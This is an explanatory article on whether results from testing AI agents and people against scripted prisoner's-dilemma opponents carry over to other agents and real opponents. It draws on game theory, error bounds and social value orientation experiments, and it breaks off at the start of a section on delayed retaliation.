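# Whether results from testing AI agents against scripted opponents hold for other agents

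## What is a scripted opponent, and what is a disposition?

Researchers who want to know how a person or an AI system treats others often have it play a game against a computer program. This program is called a scripted opponent, or script, because it follows a rule that the researchers fix before the test. They count how often the tested agent cooperates and how many points it earns, and they report the result as a fact about the agent. Strictly, the result describes only how that agent played against that program. Anyone who wants to act on it also needs to know how well it predicts a different agent's results against the same program, or the same agent's results against a different opponent.

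### The game and the three standard scripts

The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Their choices together determine each player's points. Each cell below lists the tested agent's points first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

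Defecting earns a player more whatever the opponent does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Yet two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. If they play the game repeatedly, defecting may no longer earn more overall, because a defection now can lead to fewer points later. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

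Two of the standard scripts, always-cooperate and always-defect, make the same move in every round, whatever the other player does. The third, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. If the tested agent cooperates, defects, then cooperates twice, tit-for-tat plays cooperate, cooperate, defect, cooperate, and both sides finish with 11 points. The same four moves earn the agent 14 points against always-cooperate and 1 point against always-defect.

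Over ten rounds the differences become large. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a test of language models, also uses ten rounds, these payoffs and these scripts, plus a fourth script that picks its moves at random. The table gives the tested agent's total for four simple plans.

| Agent's plan over ten rounds | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat |
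|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate every time | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Defect every time | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Play tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Always defecting is the best plan against the first two scripts but a poor one against the third, tit-for-tat. An agent that cares only about its own points therefore has to work out which script it is facing. It should cooperate with tit-for-tat, at least until the last round, and always defect against the other two.

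A scripted opponent can react to the tested agent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model plays five fixed opponents, two of which respond to its moves. One is tit-for-tat, and the other is grim trigger, which cooperates until the model defects once and then defects for the rest of the game. The prompt doesn't identify the opponent, so the model has only the history of play to go on. Both opponents are still scripts because neither learns during the game. Tit-for-tat follows the same rule in its hundredth round as in its second, whereas a human opponent might have grown suspicious or bored by then.

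The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the standard set famous, although the scripts themselves are older. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) reported a computer tournament with entrants recruited mainly from experts in game theory. They submitted 14 programs, and each played 200-round matches against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, scored the most points, and it won again in a second tournament with 63 programs. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that psychologists had been using tit-for-tat with people well before Axelrod's tournaments.

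### Why researchers use scripts

When two people play each other and cooperation collapses in the fourth round, it is hard to tell who caused it, since each was responding to the other. A scripted opponent follows the same rule against every tested agent, so the rule cannot explain a difference between two agents, though chance still can if the script or the agent has a random element.

Scripts are also easy to rerun decades later, which isn't possible with the human subjects of an experiment. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code of the 63 programs to run on modern machines and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs.

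March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 economic experiments with computer players and found several other reasons for using them. Computer players save money on payments to participants, simplify the instructions, and can supply a type of partner that a researcher could not count on finding in the laboratory, such as one that follows a particular theory exactly.

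According to March, experimenters who use computer players gain control but lose realism. He finds that people tend to act more selfishly when they know they are playing a computer. Psychologists have often avoided this by hiding the computer. Van den Bergh, Dewitte and De Cremer describe the usual procedure in *Are Prosocials Unique in Their Egalitarianism?*, where experimenters let participants believe they are playing each other while a program makes the replies. March left out studies that deceived their participants, so his finding may not hold for people who don't know they are playing a computer.

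### Disposition and skill

A disposition is a lasting tendency in what an agent pursues and how it responds to others. Skill is how well the agent can get what it pursues. The two are easy to confuse in a game that awards points, because the score looks like a measure of skill.

Suppose two agents understand the prisoner's dilemma perfectly, but one wants as many points as possible for itself and the other wants a good and equal result for both players. Against tit-for-tat, both cooperate, and their choices differ only in the last round, if at all. Against always-cooperate, the first defects every round and earns 50 points, while the second cooperates every round and earns 30. The second deliberately gives up 20 points that it could get only at the other player's expense. An agent that repeatedly defects against tit-for-tat is harder to interpret. It may care about something other than its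 own total, or it may not have noticed that the opponent is copying it.

Results from language models suggest that models with similar skill can have different dispositions. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games, some against scripts and some against other models. The models scored much alike on coordination and depth of strategic reasoning, with standard deviations of 6% and 11% of the mean, respectively. Their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Skill alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap when the skill scores are so close. Because the study mixed scripts with live opponents, these two rates do not isolate how the models respond to any one script.

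Even here, disposition is hard to separate from skill. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth and last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Affonso reads this as a sign that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but he acknowledges that it may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. The way a test records moves can also make the two hard to separate. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the program records a defection whenever it cannot read a valid move in the model's answer after one retry, so a model that is bad at following the answer format would look uncooperative.

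### How researchers measure what people pursue

Researchers can measure at least part of a person's disposition without an opponent. One such part is social value orientation, the weight a person gives to someone else's outcome relative to their own. Researchers commonly distinguish three types. Prosocials seek good and equal outcomes for both people. Individualists seek the most for themselves, with little regard for what the other gets. Competitors seek the largest lead over the other, even if that means getting somewhat less themselves.

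Moves in a prisoner's dilemma are a poor guide to these motives because they also depend on what the player expects the other to do. A prosocial who expects betrayal may defect. To avoid this problem, the psychologists Messick and McClintock introduced the decomposed game in 1968, in which one person chooses how many points they and a stranger each get, and the stranger makes no choice. For example, the options might be 80 points each; 90 for oneself and 50 for the other; or 80 for oneself and 20 for the other. A prosocial takes the first and an individualist the second. Only a competitor has reason to take the third, which gives up 10 points compared with the second to widen the lead from 40 to 60.

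Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, turned this idea into a finer instrument, the slider measure. The participant sees six lines, each a continuous range of divisions between two endpoints, and marks the preferred point on each. One line runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to the reverse. Another holds one's own payoff at 85 while the other's varies from 15 to 85. The researcher averages the points given to self and to other over the six lines and converts them into an angle:

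angle = arctan [(mean for other − 50) / (mean for self − 50)]

A larger angle means more weight on the other person. Angles between 22.45 and 57.15 degrees count as prosocial, those between −12.04 and 22.45 as individualist, and anything below −12.04 as competitive. (Above 57.15 lie the altruists, who put the other person first and hardly ever turn up.)

Someone who takes the most for themselves on every line, and is generous on the one line where that doesn't reduce their own points, averages 92.5 for self and about 55.8 for the other, an angle of 7.82 degrees. A perfectly consistent competitor averages 90 and about 38.3, an angle of −16.26 degrees. On average, the competitor gives up 2.5 points per line to leave the other person 17.5 points worse off.

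Murphy and colleagues tried the slider and two older measures on 56 people at a European university. On average, the measures classified about 59% of them as prosocial, about 35% as individualist and only about 3%, or one or two people, as competitors. Any experiment comparing all three types will therefore have to screen many participants to find enough competitors.

Slider results were also fairly stable. Of 46 people who took the slider twice, a week apart, 41 landed in the same category, and the two sets of angles correlated at 0.915. But a week is a short time to test for a lasting tendency. When another 100 people took the slider and then played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, angle and cooperation were only weakly correlated (0.239), so the angle accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in what they did. Cooperation also depends on what a person expects of the other player,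 which the slider does not measure.

The three labels also simplify players' motives. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that individualists, who by definition should not care about the other player's score, gave up their own points when cooperation would have left the opponent slightly ahead.

### Two directions of generalisation

A test result can fail to carry over in two different ways, and evidence about one of them does not settle the other.

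The first question is whether a result holds when the script stays the same and the tested agent changes. For example, if one agent cooperates with tit-for-tat, will another? Kuhlman and Marshello studied this in 1975 with people whose social orientations they had measured. The question arises for AI systems whenever someone applies a result from one model to another, or to a later version of the same model.

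In the second, the tested agent stays the same and the opponent changes. The self-interested agent described earlier would look like a reliable cooperator to anyone who tested it only against tit-for-tat and like an exploiter to anyone who tested it only against always-cooperate, though both would have observed its behavior correctly.

Tit-for-tat's record is a good example of this second kind of failure, because the tested agent is a program and cannot have changed between tests. In Axelrod's first tournament it averaged 504 points a match, where unbroken mutual cooperation would have brought 600. Its scores ranged from 600 against several entries to 225 against one. Rapoport and colleagues took the eight entries that were never the first to defect and matched them only with one another. Tit-for-tat, which had won the full tournament, tied for last place in this group.

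Knight and colleagues found something similar when they enlarged the field of the second tournament from 63 programs to 272. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally finished third, now ranked above every other entry from 1980, including tit-for-tat. Adding programs can lower the rank of any old one, but these two old programs changed order because their relative success depended on whom they were playing. When the original entries were still in the majority, tit-for-tat was hard to displace, so its success does carry over to opponents that resemble the first ones.

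In practice, the agent and the opponent often change together. A company might test one model against tit-for-tat and a year later use its successor to negotiate with customers. If the successor behaves badly, the company cannot tell from the original test whether the cause is the new model or the switch from tit-for-tat to customers.

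## What can a test against fixed scripts show in principle?

A score depends on both players, so let V(a, s) be the average score that a tested agent a earns against an opponent s. In the ten-round game above, V(always defect, tit-for-tat) is 14 and V(always defect, always-cooperate) is 50. Averaging matters only if at least one player makes random choices, because otherwise every game between the two comes out the same. V can also measure something other than points, such as how often the agent cooperates.

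Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) use a similar notation in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* for a contest between language-model agents. Their score depends on the tested agent's strategy and on a scenario, which combines the rules of the game with the other players' strategy. V(a, s) is simpler because it keeps the rules fixed, though outside the laboratory the rules usually change too.

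A scripted test averages V(a, s) over the scripts the researchers chose. The two kinds of generalisation described earlier involve using this average to infer V(b, s), for another agent b, or V(a, t), for a real opponent t. Each inference needs a further assumption.

### From one agent to another

The crudest assumption is that b will score whatever a scored. A more reasonable one is that there is no moderation, which means that a change of script changes every agent's score by the same amount. Agents may then differ in their overall level, but one test of b against a single script s is enough to predict its score against any other script t that a has played:

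V(b, t) = V(b, s) + [V(a, t) − V(a, s)]

The standard scripts already break this rule. Suppose researchers find that an agent scores 50 against always-cooperate and 14 against tit-for-tat, a drop of 36. They then test a second agent against always-cooperate only, and it scores 30. The formula predicts that the second agent will score −6 against tit-for-tat, but the lowest possible total in the game is 0. If the first agent always defects and the second always cooperates, the second scores 30 against tit-for-tat.

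Affonso's results suggest that the effect of an opponent's behavior commonly differs between language models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 72.2% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 1.5% of the time after a defection. GPT-5 Nano hardly reacted (2.1% and 1.0%), and LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). These figures, too, mix scripts with live opponents, but they suggest that switching from a friendly script to a hostile one probably would not change all three models' cooperation by the same amount.

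The weaker claim that agents cooperate more with a friendly opponent than with a hostile one assumes only that the effect has the same sign for every agent, even if its size varies. On Affonso's figures, LLaMA 3.3 70B would probably be an exception even to this weaker assumption.

### From scripts to real opponents

Now keep the agent fixed and change the opponents. Let P(s) be the share of the test games played against opponent s, and Q(s) the share of real games against that opponent. The test estimates the sum of P(s)V(a, s), and the score people care about is the sum of Q(s)V(a, s). If the shares match, so do the scores. If they don't, the possible error depends on how far apart the two mixes are. The usual measure of that is the total variation distance:

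TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

It is the share of opponents that one would have to replace to turn one mix into the other, so it runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no opponent in common. The error then has a simple limit:

|test score − real score| ≤ B × TV(P, Q)

Here B is the payoff range, the gap between the agent's highest and lowest possible scores. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a short proof of the general result. Subtracting the midpoint of the range from every score shifts both averages by the same amount, so the error stays the same, and no score is then further than B/2 from zero. The error therefore cannot exceed B/2 times the sum of |P(s) − Q(s)|, which equals B × TV(P, Q).

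Suppose half the opponents in a test play tit-for-tat and half always cooperate. Among the real opponents, half play tit-for-tat, 30% always cooperate and 20% always defect. Replacing a fifth of the test opponents would turn the first mix into the second, so the distance between them is 0.2. Ten-round totals run from 0 to 50, so the agent's average total can differ between the two mixes by at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 points.

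| Agent's plan | Score in the test | Score with real opponents | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect every time | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Cooperate every time | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Play tit-for-tat | 30 | 25.8 | 4.2 |

All three errors are below 10, but the ranking has changed. Always defecting was the best plan in the test and is now tied for last. A limit on the error in each score does not guarantee that scores close together will keep their order.

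A narrower range gives a tighter limit. An agent that always defects can't score below 10 or above 50, so its range is 40 and its limit is 8, which equals the error in the table. The other two plans have ranges of 30 and 21, and their errors also equal their limits. This happens because the real mix swaps the opponent each plan does best against for the one it does worst against. So no general formula using only the range and the distance could give a lower limit. Researchers who know the real mix, and have tested the agent against every opponent in it, can remove the error by reweighting the scores.

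The calculation assumes that nobody chose or trained the agent for its results against these particular scripts. *AI Evaluation* (2014) warns that developers who know a test's standard opponents can specialise their systems to them. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) compares methods that use language models to write game-playing strategies and improve them against a set of training opponents. Strategies from one method, ShinkaEvolve, won 78% of games against the five training opponents but 34% against five others. The two sets had no opponents in common, so the distance is 1 and the limit allows a gap of any size.

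Choosing the toughest possible opponent doesn't solve the problem either. In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017), defenders trained against an attacker that played perfectly did well against it but failed against a different attacker that was easier in theory.

### Opponents that no script covers

The same difficulty arises with almost any real opponent, since few play exactly like a script. For example, an opponent might follow tit-for-tat but defect by accident in 2% of the rounds where it should cooperate. That makes it a different program, so its distance from a test that used only tit-for-tat is 1. The limit is then the full 50 points, the same as before the test.

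Comparing histories of play instead of programs gives a lower limit here. Over ten rounds, at least 82% of games with this opponent have no accident and look identical to games with real tit-for-tat. The distance between the two sets of histories is therefore at most 0.18, which lowers the limit to about 9 points. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) uses a limit of this kind for an agent that repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) has a version for several agents, which uses the largest difference between two opponents' behavior in any one situation.

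But someone has to know that the accidents happen 2% of the time. For human customers or another company's AI system, nobody has that figure, and the opponent may react in ways that no script does. For example, an agent that never defects first sees only cooperation from always-cooperate and tit-for-tat, and only defection from always-defect. It never meets an opponent that defects once and then tries to restore cooperation. If real opponents do that, reweighting the three scores can't help, because the test contains no example of how the agent responds. Opponents that learn are even harder to account for, because their behavior depends partly on the agent they have been playing.

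### Differences that a script can hide

Four well-known strategies, each now used as the tested agent, can show how much a test can miss in this way: always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger (which defects forever after one defection) and win-stay-lose-shift. Win-stay-lose-shift starts by cooperating, repeats its move if that move just earned 3 or 5 points, and switches if it earned 0 or 1.

The table shows each agent's first four moves (C for cooperate, D for defect) against four scripts.

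| Tested agent | Script plays C C C C | Script plays D D D D | Script plays D C C C | Script plays D D C C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | C C C C | C C C C | C C C C | C C C C |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C C | C D D D | C D C C | C D D C |
| Grim trigger | C C C C | C D D D | C D D D | C D D D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C C C C | C D C D | C D D D | C D C C |

Against always-cooperate, the four behave identically however long the game lasts. Always-defect separates all of them except tit-for-tat and grim trigger, because it never gives the agent a chance to forgive. A script that defects once and then cooperates separates those two, but it doesn't separate grim trigger from win-stay-lose-shift, which keeps defecting because defection keeps earning 5 points. Together, always-defect and the defect-once script distinguish all four. The script in the last column does so by itself by the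 fourth round.

Adding a tit-for-tat script would not help separate a tit-for-tat agent from a grim trigger agent, since both would cooperate with it throughout. The three standard scripts therefore give the two agents the same ten-round totals: 30 against always-cooperate, 9 against always-defect and 30 against tit-for-tat. Against an opponent that defects once and then cooperates, tit-for-tat scores 29 and grim trigger 45. *AI Evaluation* raises the general question of whether a set of opponents can discriminate between the systems under test. Always-cooperate is a poor choice by that standard, at least for testing agents that never defect first.

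Real data can have the same problem. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 and then estimated which of six strategies best fitted each side's moves. For GPT-5.2, the estimated share of tit-for-tat was 90% when the players could not chat, 47% when they chatted once before each game and 64% when they chatted before every round. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the differences to the histories the model faced. Five of the six strategies cooperate until somebody defects, so only the rounds after a defection help to distinguish them. In the two chat conditions, fewer than one round in six came after a defection.

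That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Grim trigger's estimated share was by far the largest (43%) when the players chatted once beforehand. About 10% of the statements in those chats set out a grim-trigger rule, compared with about 1% when the players chatted every round, so GPT-5.2 may sometimes have been following a rule it had just announced.

Opponents can be hard to tell apart too. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for learning agents, includes two partners that punish defection permanently, one after a single defection and the other after two. An agent that always cooperates can't tell which partner it has met. It could find out only by defecting, which would permanently end cooperation with the stricter partner. The sensible course is to cooperate, but then the researchers never learn whether the agent would take advantage of a partner it knew to be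 more tolerant.

### How much of an agent's behavior one game shows

Before round 10 the opponent has made nine moves with two choices each time, so it could have produced any of 2⁹ = 512 sequences. A deterministic agent playing against a deterministic script faces only one of them, and faces the same one if the test is repeated. Over the whole game, the agent might have to choose a move in any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations, and a single game reveals its choice in ten.

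Random scripts reach more situations, but slowly. A hundred games against an opponent that picks each move by flipping a fair coin would cover at most 100 of the 512 sequences.

These numbers apply when we assume nothing about the agent, but researchers usually assume a good deal. If the agent's move depends only on what both players did in the previous round, five facts describe it completely: its opening move and its response to each of the four possible outcomes. A few well-chosen scripts can then show nearly everything that matters. The assumption is often sensible, but a short test can't confirm it. An agent might follow tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, as a self-interested player would. Language models typically receive the whole history of the game in their prompt, so their moves can depend on more than the previous round.

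### What scripts are good for

Long before anyone tested language models, psychologists argued about a similar question, whether laboratory findings generalise to real life. In 1983 Douglas Mook replied to critics that many experiments were never meant to generalise. They test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, and even an artificial result can show that something is possible. *Promises and Perils of Experimentation* says that external validity (whether a finding holds outside the experiment) is not needed for testing a theory but matters for documenting a phenomenon or advising policymakers. A company deciding whether to deploy a negotiating agent is in much the same position as the policymaker.

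Scripted tests are most useful for refuting general claims. If a developer says that an agent will earn at least 20 points in ten rounds against any opponent, one script that holds it to 9 refutes the claim, even if no real opponent plays that way. The lowest score in a test is therefore worth reporting alongside the average. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes an agent's average return from its robustness against a "nemesis", an opponent that plays only to minimise the agent's return. A nemesis could always copy the most damaging script, so an agent's guaranteed score can't be higher than its lowest average score against any script, and it may well be lower.

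*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) tests agents for the video game StarCraft II against seven fixed opponents, as a compromise between measures that are easy to run and a wide panel of human players. It reports two summary figures, a rating based on all the results and a figure that depends on the agent's lowest win rate against the reference agents.

A script also lets researchers change one thing at a time. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), three language models played opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability, which the experimenters raised step by step. Nothing else about the opponents changed, so a steady shift in a model's play across those steps must be a response to the probability.

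Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) used the defect-once script in a similar way in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the single defection, even when they reordered the options, relabelled them or changed points to dollars or coins. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3. The script was the same, so the added information must have caused the change.

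It is less clear why GPT-4 refused to forgive. Its refusal looks like a grudge, but it also earns the most points against an opponent that will cooperate whatever happens, as Akata and colleagues acknowledge. When they told GPT-4 in advance exactly what the script would do, it defected in every round, as an agent maximizing only its own points would.

They also used a script to look for a specific weakness. In a coordination game, both players do better by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one, and people often settle this by taking turns. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a script that alternated between the two options. It did better when the prompt asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, so it had failed at least partly because it didn't use a prediction it was able to make. This failure is informative even if real partners don't alternate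 perfectly. If GPT-4 had passed, the result would have shown only that it could coordinate with a partner that alternated in exactly that way.

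## Do people with different motives respond differently to the same script?

Changing the script may affect two agents by very different amounts, in which case one agent's results are a poor guide to the other's. In 1975 the psychologists Kuhlman and Marshello tested whether this happens with people, and whether a measure of someone's motives could predict how that person would respond.

They measured social value orientation with four classes of decomposed games (choices between divisions of points). Participants then played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, always-cooperate or always-defect. The table gives the results as Van Lange and Visser (1999), in *Locomotion in Social Dilemmas*, summarise them. (Kuhlman and Marshello called the first group "cooperative" instead of prosocial.)

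| | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prosocials** | Cooperated | Cooperated | Defected |
| **Individualists** | Cooperated much less | Cooperated | Defected |
| **Competitors** | Defected | Defected | Defected |

The three groups would have looked the same if always-defect had been the only script. Tit-for-tat alone would have distinguished competitors from the other two groups, but not individualists from prosocials. Always-cooperate alone would have distinguished all three, because individualists cooperated with it much less than prosocials did, and competitors didn't cooperate with it at all.

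The table also changes the meaning of an older result. Van Lange and Visser describe a consistent finding, which Oskamp reviewed in 1971, that people cooperate more with tit-for-tat than with always-cooperate. In the 1975 pattern, only the individualists behave that way. Suppose for simplicity that "cooperated" in the table means 100% cooperation and any other entry means none. In the sample that Murphy and colleagues measured, with about 59% prosocials and 35% individualists, average cooperation would be 94% with tit-for-tat and 59% with always-cooperate. The individualists would account for the whole gap, so a group without them would show no difference.

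### Deriving the pattern from three motives

Simple assumptions about what each type wants are enough to reproduce this pattern. Let x be the player's own points and y the opponent's.

- An individualist maximises x.
- A competitor maximises x − y.
- A prosocial maximises x + y − |x − y|, which is the joint total minus the gap between the players.

The prosocial formula equals twice the smaller of the two totals, so the only way to increase it is to help whichever player has less.

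The next table applies the formulas to 30 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which differ from those in the original experiment. Bold marks the better plan for each type.

| Script | Player's plan | Points (player, script) | Value to an individualist | Value to a competitor | Value to a prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | Always cooperate | 90, 90 | 90 | 0 | **180** |
| Always-cooperate | Always defect | 150, 0 | **150** | **150** | 0 |
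| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 90, 90 | **90** | 0 | **180** |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defect | 34, 29 | 34 | **5** | 58 |
| Always-defect | Always cooperate | 0, 150 | 0 | −150 | 0 |
| Always-defect | Always defect | 30, 30 | **30** | **0** | **60** |

The better plan matches the 1975 pattern in all nine cases, differing only in degree in one. Real individualists cooperated less with the always-cooperate script but did not stop altogether.

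The equality term matters most against always-defect. A player who wanted only the largest joint total would cooperate in all 30 rounds, because that gives the player 0 and the opponent 150, while defecting throughout gives each of them 30. Prosocials defected instead. The equality term accounts for this by subtracting the gap between the two scores from the joint total. If w is the weight on the gap, cooperating is worth 150 − 150w and defecting is worth 60, so a prosocial defects whenever w is above 0.6.

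Equality can't explain everything either. Someone who defected against tit-for-tat for 29 rounds and then cooperated once would tie at 33 points each. A player who cared only about equality would find that as good as the 90 points each from steady cooperation. Steady cooperation is the better choice because its joint total is higher.

Van den Bergh and colleagues trace the combination of the two goals to Van Lange's 1999 model. The older definition of a prosocial included only the joint total. The formula therefore came after the evidence that prosocials stop cooperating with uncooperative opponents, so in that case it fits known results but did not predict them.

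Rewriting the payoffs of a single round in the same way shows why the types respond differently. To a prosocial, mutual cooperation is worth 6, mutual defection 2 and any mismatch 0, so the best choice is to match the opponent. Defecting improves a competitor's lead by 5 points whatever the opponent does. Merrick and Shafi (2013), in *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, apply the same idea to artificial agents motivated by power, affiliation or achievement. Rewriting the payoffs to suit an agent's motive can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game with different stable outcomes. In their simulations, agents with different motives behave differently as a result.

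### Why competitors defect against tit-for-tat

The competitors' behavior against tit-for-tat is harder to explain than it looks from the table, which leaves out plans that mix cooperation and defection. A player who cooperates for 29 rounds and defects in the 30th finishes with 92 points to tit-for-tat's 87, the same 5-point lead that steady defection gives.

No plan can beat tit-for-tat by more than 5 points. A first defection puts the player 5 points ahead, and the lead stays at 5 while both sides defect. When the player returns to cooperation, tit-for-tat is still copying the last defection and wins the 5 points back. The final lead is therefore 5 if the player's last move is a defection and 0 otherwise. A competitor who knew when the game would end and cared even slightly about their own total should cooperate until the last round and then defect.

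A competitor might still defect throughout for at least three reasons. One who doesn't know which round is the last can be sure of finishing ahead only by defecting in every round. Another may consider each round separately, in which case defection always looks better. A third may not have noticed that the opponent is copying. All three make exactly the same moves, though only the third reason reflects a lack of skill.

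Researchers can assign scripts at random but not orientations, so something other than orientation may explain why people respond differently to the same script. Van Lange, Otten and colleagues (1997), in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations*, propose that people's orientations come partly from their dealings with others between early childhood and young adulthood. If so, competitors may also expect less of other people, as Kelley and Stahelski's 1970 work on real pairs suggested, and that could also lead them to defect. This explanation becomes less convincing after many rounds against always-cooperate, which gives a player no reason to expect a defection.

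### The same people against all three scripts

Van Lange and Visser ran a larger version of the experiment in Amsterdam, with one important change to the game. They recruited 180 people through the university paper and asked each to choose among three ways of dividing points in each of nine decomposed games. Anyone who made at least six choices of the same type counted as prosocial, individualist or competitor. This left out 39 people, more than a fifth of the sample. Van Lange and Visser also removed people who had misunderstood the instructions, which left 65 prosocials, 39 individualists and 31 competitors.

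Each participant played 18 rounds against each of the three scripts, believing their partners were other people in the session. The order of the scripts varied and made no detectable difference.

The change let players alter the stakes by choosing among five versions of the game. In all five, a player who defected against a cooperator won 50 points and the cooperator lost 50. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points in version 1 and 34 in version 5, and mutual defection cost them the same amounts. A higher version therefore made each player depend more on what the other did. The participant and the script took turns choosing the version for the next two rounds, and the script always chose version 1 for some participants and version 5 for others.

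The table shows Van Lange and Visser's averages for the last 16 rounds against each script, converted from cooperative moves out of four to percentages.

| Cooperation rate | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocials | 70.0% | 69.5% | 21.8% |
| Individualists | 71.5% | 63.5% | 25.8% |
| Competitors | 57.5% | 42.0% | 16.0% |

The effect of the script again depended on people's motives (p < .005). Competitors cooperated less than the other two groups taken together, by about 25 percentage points against tit-for-tat, 13 against always-cooperate and 7 against always-defect.

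Ignoring people's motives can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose a researcher has tested prosocials against both friendly scripts but competitors only against always-cooperate. Prosocials cooperated 70.0% of the time with always-cooperate and 69.5% with tit-for-tat. If the change of script affected everyone equally, competitors, who cooperated 57.5% of the time with always-cooperate, would cooperate 57% of the time with tit-for-tat. They actually did so 42% of the time. All three groups did, however, cooperate more with a friendly script than with a hostile one.

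Which group earned the most points depended on the script. Against always-cooperate, competitors averaged about 36 points a round and the others about 34. Against tit-for-tat, competitors averaged 2.5, compared with 13.3 for prosocials and 10.4 for individualists. The evidence is weaker for points than for cooperation, because the overall test of whether the script's effect on players' own points depended on their motive fell short of the usual 5% threshold. However, a planned comparison of competitors with everyone else, and of tit-for-tat with the other scripts, was clearly significant (p < .01).

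The players' choice of stakes followed a similar pattern. All three groups chose high stakes with always-cooperate (an average of about 4.2) and lower stakes with always-defect (about 2.9). With tit-for-tat, prosocials chose 4.25 on average and individualists 4.04, but competitors only 3.60. Van Lange and Visser argue that competitors were withdrawing from an opponent they couldn't beat. If so, tit-for-tat drives away people who would otherwise keep defecting against it, an advantage that an ordinary repeated game can't show.

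Participants' motives also affected how they responded to the stakes the script chose. When the script always picked version 5, prosocials and individualists tended to move toward that version, while competitors tended to move away from it. The script's choice of stakes was separate from whether it cooperated, so motives affect responses to more than a script's cooperation.

### Where the two experiments disagree

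In Van Lange and Visser's study, individualists cooperated with the always-cooperate script as readily as prosocials did, whereas individualists in the 1975 study had cooperated with it much less. Competitors cooperated with it more than half the time, although in the 1975 pattern they defect against everyone.

The formulas do no better. The always-cooperate script cooperates whatever the player does, so an individualist who always defected would have earned 50 points in every round, but the individualists averaged about 34.

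Van Lange and Visser had predicted the change among individualists and attribute it to the option to alter the stakes. A partner who can choose the next version has some power over the player, so the player has a reason to stay on good terms. The script had no such power, because it selected versions regardless of how participants played, but they thought they were playing a person and could not have known that.

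The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it because Van Lange and Visser had no comparison group that played without the option, as they acknowledge. The size of the temptation to defect may also have affected the results. Defecting gained a player 48 points in version 1 but only 24 in version 4 and 16 in version 5, and players facing a cooperative script mostly chose high versions. The rewards were also modest. Points were supposed to improve a participant's chances in a raffle for book vouchers worth 25 guilders each, about 13 dollars at the exchange rate the paper uses.

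In both experiments, the effect of a script depended on people's motives, but the experiments differed in which groups responded in which way. Anyone who used the 1975 results to predict how individualists would respond in 1999 would have been badly wrong. The scripts were the same in both experiments, but the game was different.

McClintock and Liebrand's 1988 experiment varied both the structure of the game and the opponent's strategy. Van den Bergh and colleagues report that it found competitors were the least sensitive to the opponent's strategy. The Amsterdam figures support this only in part, because competitors are the least sensitive group when some scripts are compared and the most sensitive when others are. Competitors cooperated about 42 percentage points less against always-defect than against always-cooperate, a slightly smaller drop than the 48 points for prosocials and 46 for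 individualists. But they cooperated 15.5 points less against tit-for-tat than against always-cooperate, compared with a drop of 8 points for individualists and almost none for prosocials.

### Slower retaliation and slower forgiveness

Tit-for-tat immediately returns both cooperation and defection. In *Elements of Reciprocity and Social Value Orientation* (2001), Parks and Rumble separated these two responses over 20 rounds by delaying each independently of the other.

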